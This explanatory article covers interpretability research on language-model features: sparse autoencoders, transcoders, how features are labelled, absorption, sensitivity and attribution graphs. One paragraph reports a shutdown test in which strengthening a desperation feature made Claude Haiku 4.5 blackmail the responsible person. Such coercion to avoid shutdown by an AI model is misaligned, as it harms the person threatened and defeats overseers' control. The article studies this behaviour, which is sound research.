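# Why single features of a language model are hard to understand on their own

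## How a model's activity is split into features

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing rather than setting its internal numbers by hand, so they cannot look up what any of those numbers is for. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a model's output from the computation inside it. In much of this work since 2023, researchers have split the model's internal activity into a very large number of components, called features, and then described the features one at a time. Many features appear to stand for something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or Arabic script. The name usually describes when a feature is active, which may not fully explain what the feature does.

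### Inside a language model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so later layers can use what an earlier layer added unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report on feature dictionaries for the Qwen models. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, though researchers also use that word for how strongly a single component fires.

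Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. In a sentence about Michael Jordan, it can carry information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The MLP works on one token at a time and consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and outputs that sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Each neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the residual stream, scaled by its output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

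### Why single neurons looked hard to read

Neurons are the obvious units to study. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older image-recognition network has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they are hard to interpret because knowing that one is active is not enough to identify which of its triggers is present.

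The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, which is a fixed pattern over the whole list of numbers, and the network expresses the concept by adding some amount of that pattern. The directions overlap slightly. With 2,048 numbers, only 2,048 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

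Suppose a model adds concept A with strength 3 and concept B with strength 2, and their directions have a cosine of 0.02. Measuring the activation along A's direction then gives 3.04 instead of 3, which is a small error. If thousands of concepts were present at once, these errors could add up and hide A's true strength. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that any one token involves only a few of the concepts the model can represent. On this account, a neuron appears to respond to a mix of concepts because it is part of many concepts' directions.

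A neuron can also become mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues considered a toy model with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the right token after A but must guess among three tokens after the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron. The group had tried to build language models with readable neurons by forcing their activity to be sparse. Those experiments failed, and together with this reasoning they persuaded the group to decompose the activity of an ordinary model after training instead. Most of the field did the same, although research from 2026 has reopened the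 question of whether neurons are such a poor unit.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers do this decomposition with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network. They run the language model over a large amount of text, save the activations from one place in the model, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few active features. An activation x is a list of n numbers, and the SAE has m features, where m is much larger than n. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues used the version below in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) to study Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

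The first stage, the encoder, computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of n learned weights, and the product eᵢ · x measures how far the activation x points in the direction of eᵢ. The offset bᵢ is also learned. ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, which means the feature is off.

The second stage, the decoder, adds up whatever is on:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

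Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, c is a constant, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The m features from one training run make up a dictionary. During training the SAE adjusts all of these weights to reduce a loss, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature strengths fᵢ, each multiplied by the length ‖dᵢ‖ of its direction, and scales the sum by λ, a number the researchers choose. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could reduce the penalty by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ proportionally longer, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

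When a dictionary has more directions than there are dimensions, infinitely many combinations of features rebuild the same activation. Only the penalty, which favors having few active features, narrows them down. This general problem is known in mathematics as compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is computationally very hard. Bricken and colleagues preferred a weaker method, the SAE, because a more powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot extract. An SAE's encoder has about the same power as one of the model's own MLP layers.

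Many recent SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their strength. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest features and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and is trained with a penalty of λ times the number of active features. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.4 becomes zero and a value of 0.9 is unchanged. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note that both designs help separate deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strong it is. They call the learned components "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts a model may represent. Most papers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that every item in a dictionary matches a concept.

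The standard loss does not depend on whether features mean anything to humans or on what the activation does in later layers. To check the effect on later layers, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model is running and measure how much worse its predictions become. SAEs that rebuild activations about equally well can differ on this test. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B that aimed at 80 and at 160 active features per token. The larger number made little difference to how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations, but it generally helped the model keep its original performance. The loss can also include the change in the model's predictions, and some researchers have begun to use this approach. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries on such a loss.

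### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, but not how an MLP computes its output from its input. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the residual stream as it enters the MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, y. The reconstruction error becomes ‖y − ŷ‖². Each feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the MLP's output. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace the computation through its features. A skip transcoder adds a direct linear map from input to output, so its features only have to cover what a linear map doesn't capture.

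Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built their analysis on a cross-layer transcoder, which covers every MLP in the model at once. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of each later one. With a(k) for the strengths of the features at layer k, and D(k→ℓ) for the decoder that carries them to layer ℓ, the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

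ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

First-layer features thus appear in the sum for every layer, and last-layer features in only one.

Cross-layer transcoders describe the model's computation in fewer steps. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's counterpart, separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed these into features at layer 1. The shorter path is easier to read, but it can hide real interactions between features. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other along the way, and the cross-layer transcoder did not. To test the whole method, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with the largest cross-layer transcoder they had trained for it. The most likely next token stayed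 the same on half of the test prompts, which included only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers run the model over a large collection of text, record how strongly the feature activates on each token, and read the passages where it activates most strongly. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20 passages for each feature, with the active tokens highlighted. One feature in the largest Sonnet dictionary was easy to label because nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

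A feature's effect on the output is a second clue to what it represents. Multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens the feature directly makes more or less likely. This works best for features in late layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 still describes top-activating texts as the standard way to characterise a feature, with promoted tokens as a supplement.

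Ameisen and colleagues found it easiest to label features that fire on a specific word, which are common in early layers, and features that promote a specific word, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, and for these the group also looked at which other features each one connects to. Some features didn't match a single concept cleanly, including one that they grouped with the features for Michael Jordan but that fires more strongly on the word "synergy".

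Since no team can read millions of features by hand, a language model usually writes the labels from the same evidence. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists three labels for one transcoder feature in layer 25 of the model Qwen3-4B. The first is "numbers", the second adds mathematical sequences, and the third includes parts of words indicating years, dates and licence versions, along with negations and certain grammatical markers. Only the third implies that the feature would be active on a sentence that contains "not" and no number. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

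A model can also score how well a label fits a feature. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus a proposed description and passages on which the feature had fired, and asked it to rate the match from 0, where the description is irrelevant to the passage, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature. They used about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which they had picked for being straightforward. Strong activations matched the labels closely. Weaker ones matched less closely, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature also fired faintly on other San Francisco landmarks. This procedure measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature fires. The group found it harder to measure sensitivity, which is whether the feature fires whenever the concept is present. A label can score well on specificity and badly on sensitivity, and researchers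 disagree about what share of all features passes either test.

### How large the dictionaries are

The table gives the size of some dictionaries from 2024 to 2026.

| Model | Type of dictionary | Features | Active per token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE, one middle layer | about 1, 4 and 34 million | under 300 | Templeton and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | cross-layer transcoder, all layers | 300,000 to 30 million | 235 in the largest | Ameisen and colleagues |
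| Gemma 3 family | SAEs, separate for each layer | 16,000 to 1 million per layer | 10 to 150 (target) | McDougall and colleagues |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families | SAEs, separate for each layer | 32,000 to 128,000 per layer | 50 or 100 | *Qwen-Scope* |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SAEs, separate for each layer | 16,000 or 65,000 per layer | 80 or 160 (target) | He and colleagues |

These totals are not directly comparable, because the 34 million features for Sonnet all describe a single layer, while the 30 million for Haiku cover the whole model. The open dictionaries of 2026 are small per layer, but the widest set in *Qwen-Scope* has about 6 million features across the 48 layers of one model. A dictionary's stated size also includes dead features. In the three Sonnet dictionaries, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about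 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live ones. The last eightfold increase in size therefore produced a little over four times as many live features.

Even the large dictionaries miss part of the activity. The Sonnet reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7%. More features generally help, but they take more compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours. Memory is another limit, but lower-precision arithmetic is easing it. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports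 using this method to fit an SAE with just over a million features on a single GPU.

The number of features active at once matters as much for interpretation. With 235 of Haiku's 30 million features active on each token, the average feature fires about once in 128,000 tokens, so labelling it takes a lot of text. A 1,000-token conversation would still produce about 235,000 activations to interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes this volume as a practical obstacle, and adds that many of the features concern syntax or word choice and have no bearing on the behaviour being studied.

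Labels make features manageable. A person can read a good label and predict fairly well which texts will activate the feature. Bricken and colleagues had two further requirements for a useful decomposition: people should be able to interpret what changes later in the model when a feature's strength changes, and the features together should explain a significant part of what the layer does. The texts that activate a feature most strongly cannot show whether a decomposition meets either requirement.

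## What a feature's label leaves out

In May 2026, Anthropic published a short experiment on two features, A and B, that look the same by the standard descriptions. Both belong to a cross-layer transcoder, sit in similar middle layers, and fire on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?" Their top-activating texts are mostly code about the colour green, and the tokens they promote are all related to green. On this evidence, "green" is a fair label for either. The researchers then inhibited each feature in turn by multiplying its strength by a negative number. The model's answer changed from "Green" to "Red" when they inhibited feature B, but did not change when they inhibited feature A.

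The two features connect to different later features. Feature A feeds features that predict the next digits of a hex colour code, which web pages use to specify colours, or recognise the syntax around such codes. Feature B feeds features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that makes the model more likely to output the word "green". If these connections explain the result, feature A should matter when the answer is a colour code, and it does. The model normally gives the hex value of green as 00FF00, but with feature A inhibited, it answered 0000FF, which is blue.

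To find out whether downstream connections help in other cases, the team collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. The team asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. For the downstream features, they used a ranking that takes into account how often two features fire together. The score is the position of the right feature in Opus's list, rescaled so that first place is 0 and last place is 1:

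normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 0.457 |
| Top-activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top-activating texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so Opus did only slightly better than chance with the texts from which most labels come. Promoted tokens added very little. Downstream features helped more, but even with all the information, the right feature was on average closer to the middle of the list than to the top. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team chose them because the features looked alike. The scores therefore indicate how little the standard descriptions help in hard cases, but they don't measure how common those cases are.

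Some similar-looking features are easier to tell apart. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", the team compared three features whose promoted tokens all suggested blue. One was a general colour feature, which was already clear from its top-activating texts. Another was about red, green and blue as a set, which became clear only when the team looked at its downstream features. The third was about naming the colour blue, and only it changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

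The same difficulty arises in safety testing. In one test scenario, an AI assistant discovers that it will be shut down and that it could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Anthropic's team found several features related to desperation and strengthened them, but only one caused the model to blackmail the person. That feature's downstream connections suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing desperation.

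### What a feature reads and what it writes

A feature's encoder controls when it fires, and its decoder controls what it then adds to the residual stream. Researchers often call these roles reading from and writing to the stream. Two features can therefore fire on the same texts but have different effects, and a feature's top-activating texts are evidence only about its encoder.

Suppose features A and B both fire with strength 4 on the word "green", and a later feature with encoder weights e promotes "green" as the answer. If the dot product of e and B's decoder direction is 0.5, B adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the later feature's input. If the dot product for A is 0, A adds nothing, no matter how strongly it fires. Neither dot product affects when A and B fire, so a person could read thousands of texts that activate them without learning about this difference.

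A transcoder's encoder and decoder work on different activations, so there is little reason to expect a feature's encoder weights to match its decoder direction. In an SAE, both describe the same activation, but they still differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared them for SAEs trained on two open models. For Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine between them was about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. At 0.8, about a third of the decoder direction's squared length lies outside the direction that the encoder measures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cosines were well below Gemma's throughout the model.

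Liu and Deng propose describing features from their weights, without any sample texts. They multiply a feature's encoder weights by the model's token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, to find which tokens tend to switch the feature on. For the decoder side, they use the feature's promoted tokens. In Llama, early features tended to match input tokens and late features output tokens, so a method that used only one side would have missed one group.

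They then checked whether the decoder side predicts real effects. They selected features whose promoted tokens form a coherent group, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models by their criteria. They removed these features one at a time on the text that activates each most strongly. Removal typically changed the score of the feature's top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. The change was typically about 0.1 or less when they instead removed a comparison feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent group of promoted tokens. Promoted tokens are therefore a good guide to what the selected features do to the output. The method gives no clear answer for the other features, and many of them may do something with no direct connection to any word.

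### Features that direct attention

One such role is to influence where the model's attention goes. Each head in an attention layer computes two short lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more information the head copies from that earlier token. A feature can change both lists by writing to the residual stream, from which the head computes them. Changing a token's query affects which earlier tokens it attends to, while changing its key affects how much attention it receives from later tokens.

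Liu and Deng measured this for every pair of features in a dictionary. If feature i is active at one token and feature j at an earlier one, the pair's contribution to the attention score is, leaving aside a normalisation step,

sᵢⱼ = (dᵢQ) · (dⱼK) / √h

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions, Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, and h is the length of its queries. They converted the scores of each feature i into shares that sum to 1, as attention itself does. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of its share goes to just ten other features. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the share of each of the ten features that attend to it most.

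By this definition, about 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% of those in Llama-3.1-8B are query specialists, while 6% and 1%, respectively, are key hubs. These figures depend heavily on the cut-offs. Lowering the first cut-off from 95% to 50% raises the share of query specialists to 73% in Gemma and 21% in Llama.

The ablation results are stronger evidence than the counts. When Liu and Deng removed a query specialist, the attention pattern at its position typically changed 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they removed a comparison feature of similar size at the same position. For key hubs, the typical ratio was 9 to 37. But the absolute effects were often small. Each token distributes a total attention of 1, and removing a key hub usually changed the average attention its position received from later tokens by about 0.001. Each feature therefore has a consistent but limited influence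 on attention, at least when it is removed alone.

In the Gemma models, features that did not promote a coherent group of tokens tended to have higher attention scores than features that did. A labelling model given only the texts on which such a feature fires will probably still find something the texts have in common. Its label may accurately describe when the feature fires, but it will not mention attention.

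### One concept, many features

Readers also tend to assume that a feature covers the whole concept its label names. How much it covers depends on what other features the dictionary contains. In a small SAE, one feature may respond to all mathematical text, while a larger SAE trained on the same activations may have separate features for algebra and geometry. This is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, in which one feature fires on tokens that start with a capital L and another on tokens that start with a lowercase l. Researchers can use the two together to detect the letter in either case, and for some purposes the split is an advantage.

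A concept that splits into many features that are hard to tell apart is more of a problem. Ameisen and colleagues often found features that seem to make the model output a particular word, and labelled them accordingly. To test one such label, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the transcoder grew larger.

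Each of these features may represent something a person could understand, such as a particular kind of context that leads to "during". But the group objects that researchers often want a different level of detail. If a researcher inhibits one "during" feature and sees no effect on a new prompt, they have learned little about how the model produces the word, because a different feature may be responsible there.

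Ameisen and colleagues dealt with this by grouping features by hand. In a prompt about a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The model's task was to complete the acronym, so all that mattered was that the word starts with D. The three features connected to the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one. Grouping by hand takes a lot of work and probably discards information. It also makes prompts harder to compare, since different members of a group may be active on each. A smaller dictionary would have broader features, but it would capture less of the model's computation.

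### Absorption and the holes it leaves

Splitting produces features narrower than expected. Absorption produces a feature that looks general but fails to fire on certain cases, because a more specific feature fires on them instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

This follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and the word "short" by a direction c, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. On the token "short", the activation contains p + c. An SAE can rebuild it with two separate features or with one feature whose direction already includes both parts. With every strength equal to 1, the standard penalty gives these costs:

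two features, p and c: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

one feature, p + c: λ‖p + c‖ = √2 λ, or about 1.41λ

Both options rebuild the activation perfectly and have the same penalty on other words that start with S. Training therefore favours the second option, which has a lower penalty on "short". This option requires the "starts with S" feature to stay off on "short", which it does if its encoder weights are p − c. These weights give 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". A penalty on the number of active features has the same result, since the second option uses one feature instead of two.

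The SAE can use one fewer active feature here only because "short" always starts with S. If c sometimes occurred without p, the combined direction would add p where it was absent and make the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four artificial concepts and an SAE with four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one concept occurred only together with another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two. The general feature still had the correct decoder direction, but its encoder failed to activate it when the more specific concept was present, so a researcher who checked only the decoder would have missed the problem.

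The group found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that picks out one direction in the activations, to detect tokens that start with S. One SAE had a feature that closely matched this direction. It fired on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

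To check whether the model used the "starts with S" component of the "short" feature, the researchers had it name the first letter of "short" and removed one feature at a time. Removing the "short" feature had a far larger effect than removing any other. They then took the "starts with S" component out of that feature's direction and repeated the test, and removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. So a feature that people would label "short" also carried the information that the word starts with S.

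Absorption occurred in every SAE the group tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the dictionary size or the number of active features did not remove it. None of the SAE features identified first letters as well as the probes did, so the activations contained information that the features failed to separate cleanly. First letters are unusually easy to test because anyone can check the right answer. For a concept such as deception, researchers have no complete list of the cases on which a feature should fire, so they could easily miss cases where it doesn't. For this reason, Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on single features to detect bias or deceptive behaviour.

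### How often a feature fires when it should

Holes of this kind lower a feature's sensitivity, which is how reliably it fires when the concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured it without a list of correct answers. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 short passages on which a feature fires and asked it to write ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires.

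The method leaves out the label because, if a feature failed to activate on a passage written from its label, either the feature or the label could be at fault. In early trials, the team found that adding an automatically generated label to the request made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise.

They applied the method to an SAE with a million features, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. So about 6% of the features that seemed easy to interpret missed at least half of the passages that resembled their own examples.

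To check whether the new passages were good matches, the team asked human judges to compare passages with a feature's real examples, without telling them where each passage came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 generated passages seemed unrelated.

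The 6% figure may be too low for the dictionary as a whole, because the team excluded features that rarely fire and features that stop firing when a passage is cut short. In the million-feature dictionaries, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample, including many of the features that depend on a longer context.

Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity. SAEs with about 65,000 features averaged between 0.92 and 0.94, while those with a million averaged between 0.85 and 0.87. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew in smaller tests of seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka, which researchers designed to reduce the problems of large dictionaries. At a given size, allowing more features to be active at once raised sensitivity.

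Larger dictionaries, though usually considered better, may have more accurate labels but features that miss more of the cases those labels describe. Ameisen and colleagues found that automatic interpretability scores improved as their transcoders grew. The tradeoff would arise if the features in the same transcoders also missed more cases with size.

### Coffee features that fire on coffins

Automatic labels can also be wrong about when a feature fires. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. One feature in layer 29 has the automatic label "references to coffee", but it fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers strongly inhibited this feature and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". Another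 feature, supposedly about Morocco, also fires on "morsel" and "morals".

In these cases, the features behaved consistently but the labels were wrong. The label "words containing 'coff'" would have predicted both the activations and the effect of steering. "Coffee" is a much more common word than "coffin", so the texts used for labelling probably contained few examples of "coffin". A better label would fix this, although Ronge and colleagues point out that the method was meant to find human concepts, not sequences of letters.

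More accurate labels might not be enough to separate features that overlap. Ronge and colleagues found five features in layer 18 with labels related to coffee, covering subjects such as cafés, drinks and the cultural significance of coffee. These may be the result of splitting, where one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues had seen a San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary become two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the coffee features had split in this way, each should respond best to its own part of the subject. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match each label and measured how all five features responded. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five sets of terms.

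The label "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was especially misleading. That feature fires after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison, but not on the word "coffee" by itself. A feature in layer 27 labeled "words related to coffee" fired on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other coffee terms in the test. The most extreme case was a feature that fires on almost 97% of all tokens, although its label is about climate change.

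The study used selected examples, so it cannot establish how often labels fail. It argues that if a few hours of looking can reveal failures like these, nobody should rely on a label where safety is at stake. That seems reasonable for untested labels, but the argument applies less to features whose effects researchers have measured.

### What labels are still good for

The same study reproduced the main successes of the method. Another coffee feature in layer 18 fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the researchers strengthened it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they inhibited it, the model stopped mentioning coffee in a sentence about a Swedish breakfast drink from Brazil. Features for regret and for making lists also changed the output as their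 labels suggested. Templeton and colleagues had reported similar results for Claude 3 Sonnet, including features for deception and sycophancy that influenced the model's answers.

Steering of this kind is useful, but a feature's label is a poor guide to how strongly to steer. Ronge and colleagues steered a feature for tennis while the model completed "My favorite sport is". The answer changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and became tennis only at 2. When they steered a feature about coffee and health, the model wrote about coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and its grammar began to suffer at 8. A user would have to find the right strength by trial and error for each feature, and possibly for each prompt.

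Labels are more dependable for finding features. A label that is only roughly right can still narrow millions of features to a few candidates. Ameisen and colleagues found that they could identify significant structure in how features work together even with imperfect labels. They made mistakes, including with features for simple addition, where they could check every possible input. But they used the labels to form hypotheses, which they tested by inhibiting features and measuring what changed.

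Ronge and colleagues would go further and put a feature's effects first, since people who use a model depend on its output. They compare this to approving a medicine on evidence of its effects on patients, without fully understanding how it works. They also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found that a feature's activation strength predicts the effect of removing it much less accurately than an estimate based on its contribution to the output. Making that estimate requires tracing the feature's influence through the rest of the model.

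## The routes by which features affect one another

A feature affects the rest of the model only through what it writes to the residual stream. This contribution may directly affect a later feature at the same token, or attention may carry it to another token. It may also activate an intermediate feature, which then affects others, or change which tokens attention reads from. Researchers can calculate all these effects, but none of them depends on the feature alone.

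### Directly through the residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of any later layer gives the strength of the direct connection between the two layers, even with many layers in between. The paper calls this product a virtual weight.

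The same calculation works for two features. For a source feature s at layer ℓₛ of a cross-layer transcoder, let dₛ(ℓ) be its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and let eₜ be the encoder vector of a target feature t at layer ℓₜ. Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight between them as

V(s→t) = [dₛ(ℓₛ) + dₛ(ℓₛ+1) + … + dₛ(ℓₜ−1)] · eₜ

The sum stops at layer ℓₜ−1 because the target reads the residual stream before the MLP in its own layer writes to it. Suppose the source is at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, and the source's decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 have dot products of 0.2, 0.15 and −0.05 with the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is their sum, 0.3. What the source writes at layer 6 or later cannot affect this target. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature writes to only one layer, so the sum has a single term.

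A virtual weight is the same on every prompt, but its effect depends on how strongly the source fires. In an attribution graph, which shows the active features on one prompt and their contributions to one another, the edge from source to target is

edge = aₛ × V(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's strength. If the source fires with strength 4, the edge in the example is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Edges that pass through attention have the same form, with a different weight.

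A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature fires if this total is above its threshold. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 0.6 has three incoming edges of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.9. The total is 0.8, so it fires. Without the edge of 0.5, the total would be 0.3 and the feature would be off. The sum is exact only because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, and the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it, at their values on the prompt.

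Elhage and colleagues studied connections instead of the contents of the residual stream because so many neurons write to the stream that its contents are hard to interpret. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This crowding also produces virtual weights between unrelated features, and many of these weights never affect what the model does.

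### Carried between tokens by attention

To affect a feature at a later token, a contribution has to pass through at least one attention head. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work separates into two parts. The query-key (QK) circuit determines which tokens the head reads from. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what it takes from those tokens and what it writes to the current one. If M is the matrix for the OV circuit, one head's contribution to the edge between two features is

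aₛ × α × (eₜ · M dₛ)

where α is the share of its attention that the target's token gives to the source's token. Suppose the source fires with strength 4 and the product in brackets is 0.5. With an attention share of 0.6, the contribution is 1.2. With a share of 0.1, it is only 0.2, although neither feature has changed.

A head can also change what a contribution represents. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2025, Chris Olah describes two simple types of head. A copying head turns a feature for X into one that makes the model output X, and a previous-token head turns a feature for X into one that represents that the previous token was X. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in their acronym prompt. Heads carried information from features for the word "Digital" to the end of the prompt, where that information promoted features for writing an acronym with a D in the right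 place.

Working out which heads carried a contribution is hard when the two features are several layers apart. At each layer, the contribution can stay where it is or pass through any one of the heads. With 16 heads per layer, there are 17² = 289 routes across two layers and 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, across five. These counts don't include the choice of tokens along the way.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoided the problem by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. They drew edges only between features in adjacent layers, so a contribution could pass through several heads in parallel but not through a chain of them. This let them measure each head's share of an edge. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLPs are not linear, unlike those in transcoders, so they may apply only to the prompt being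 studied.

### Through intermediate features

Many effects take more than one step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

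The Dallas features also had a more direct route to "Austin" that did not go through Texas. To estimate a feature's total influence, researchers therefore have to combine routes of different lengths. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every edge and scale the edges into each feature so that they sum to 1. With A as the matrix of these scaled edges, the total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

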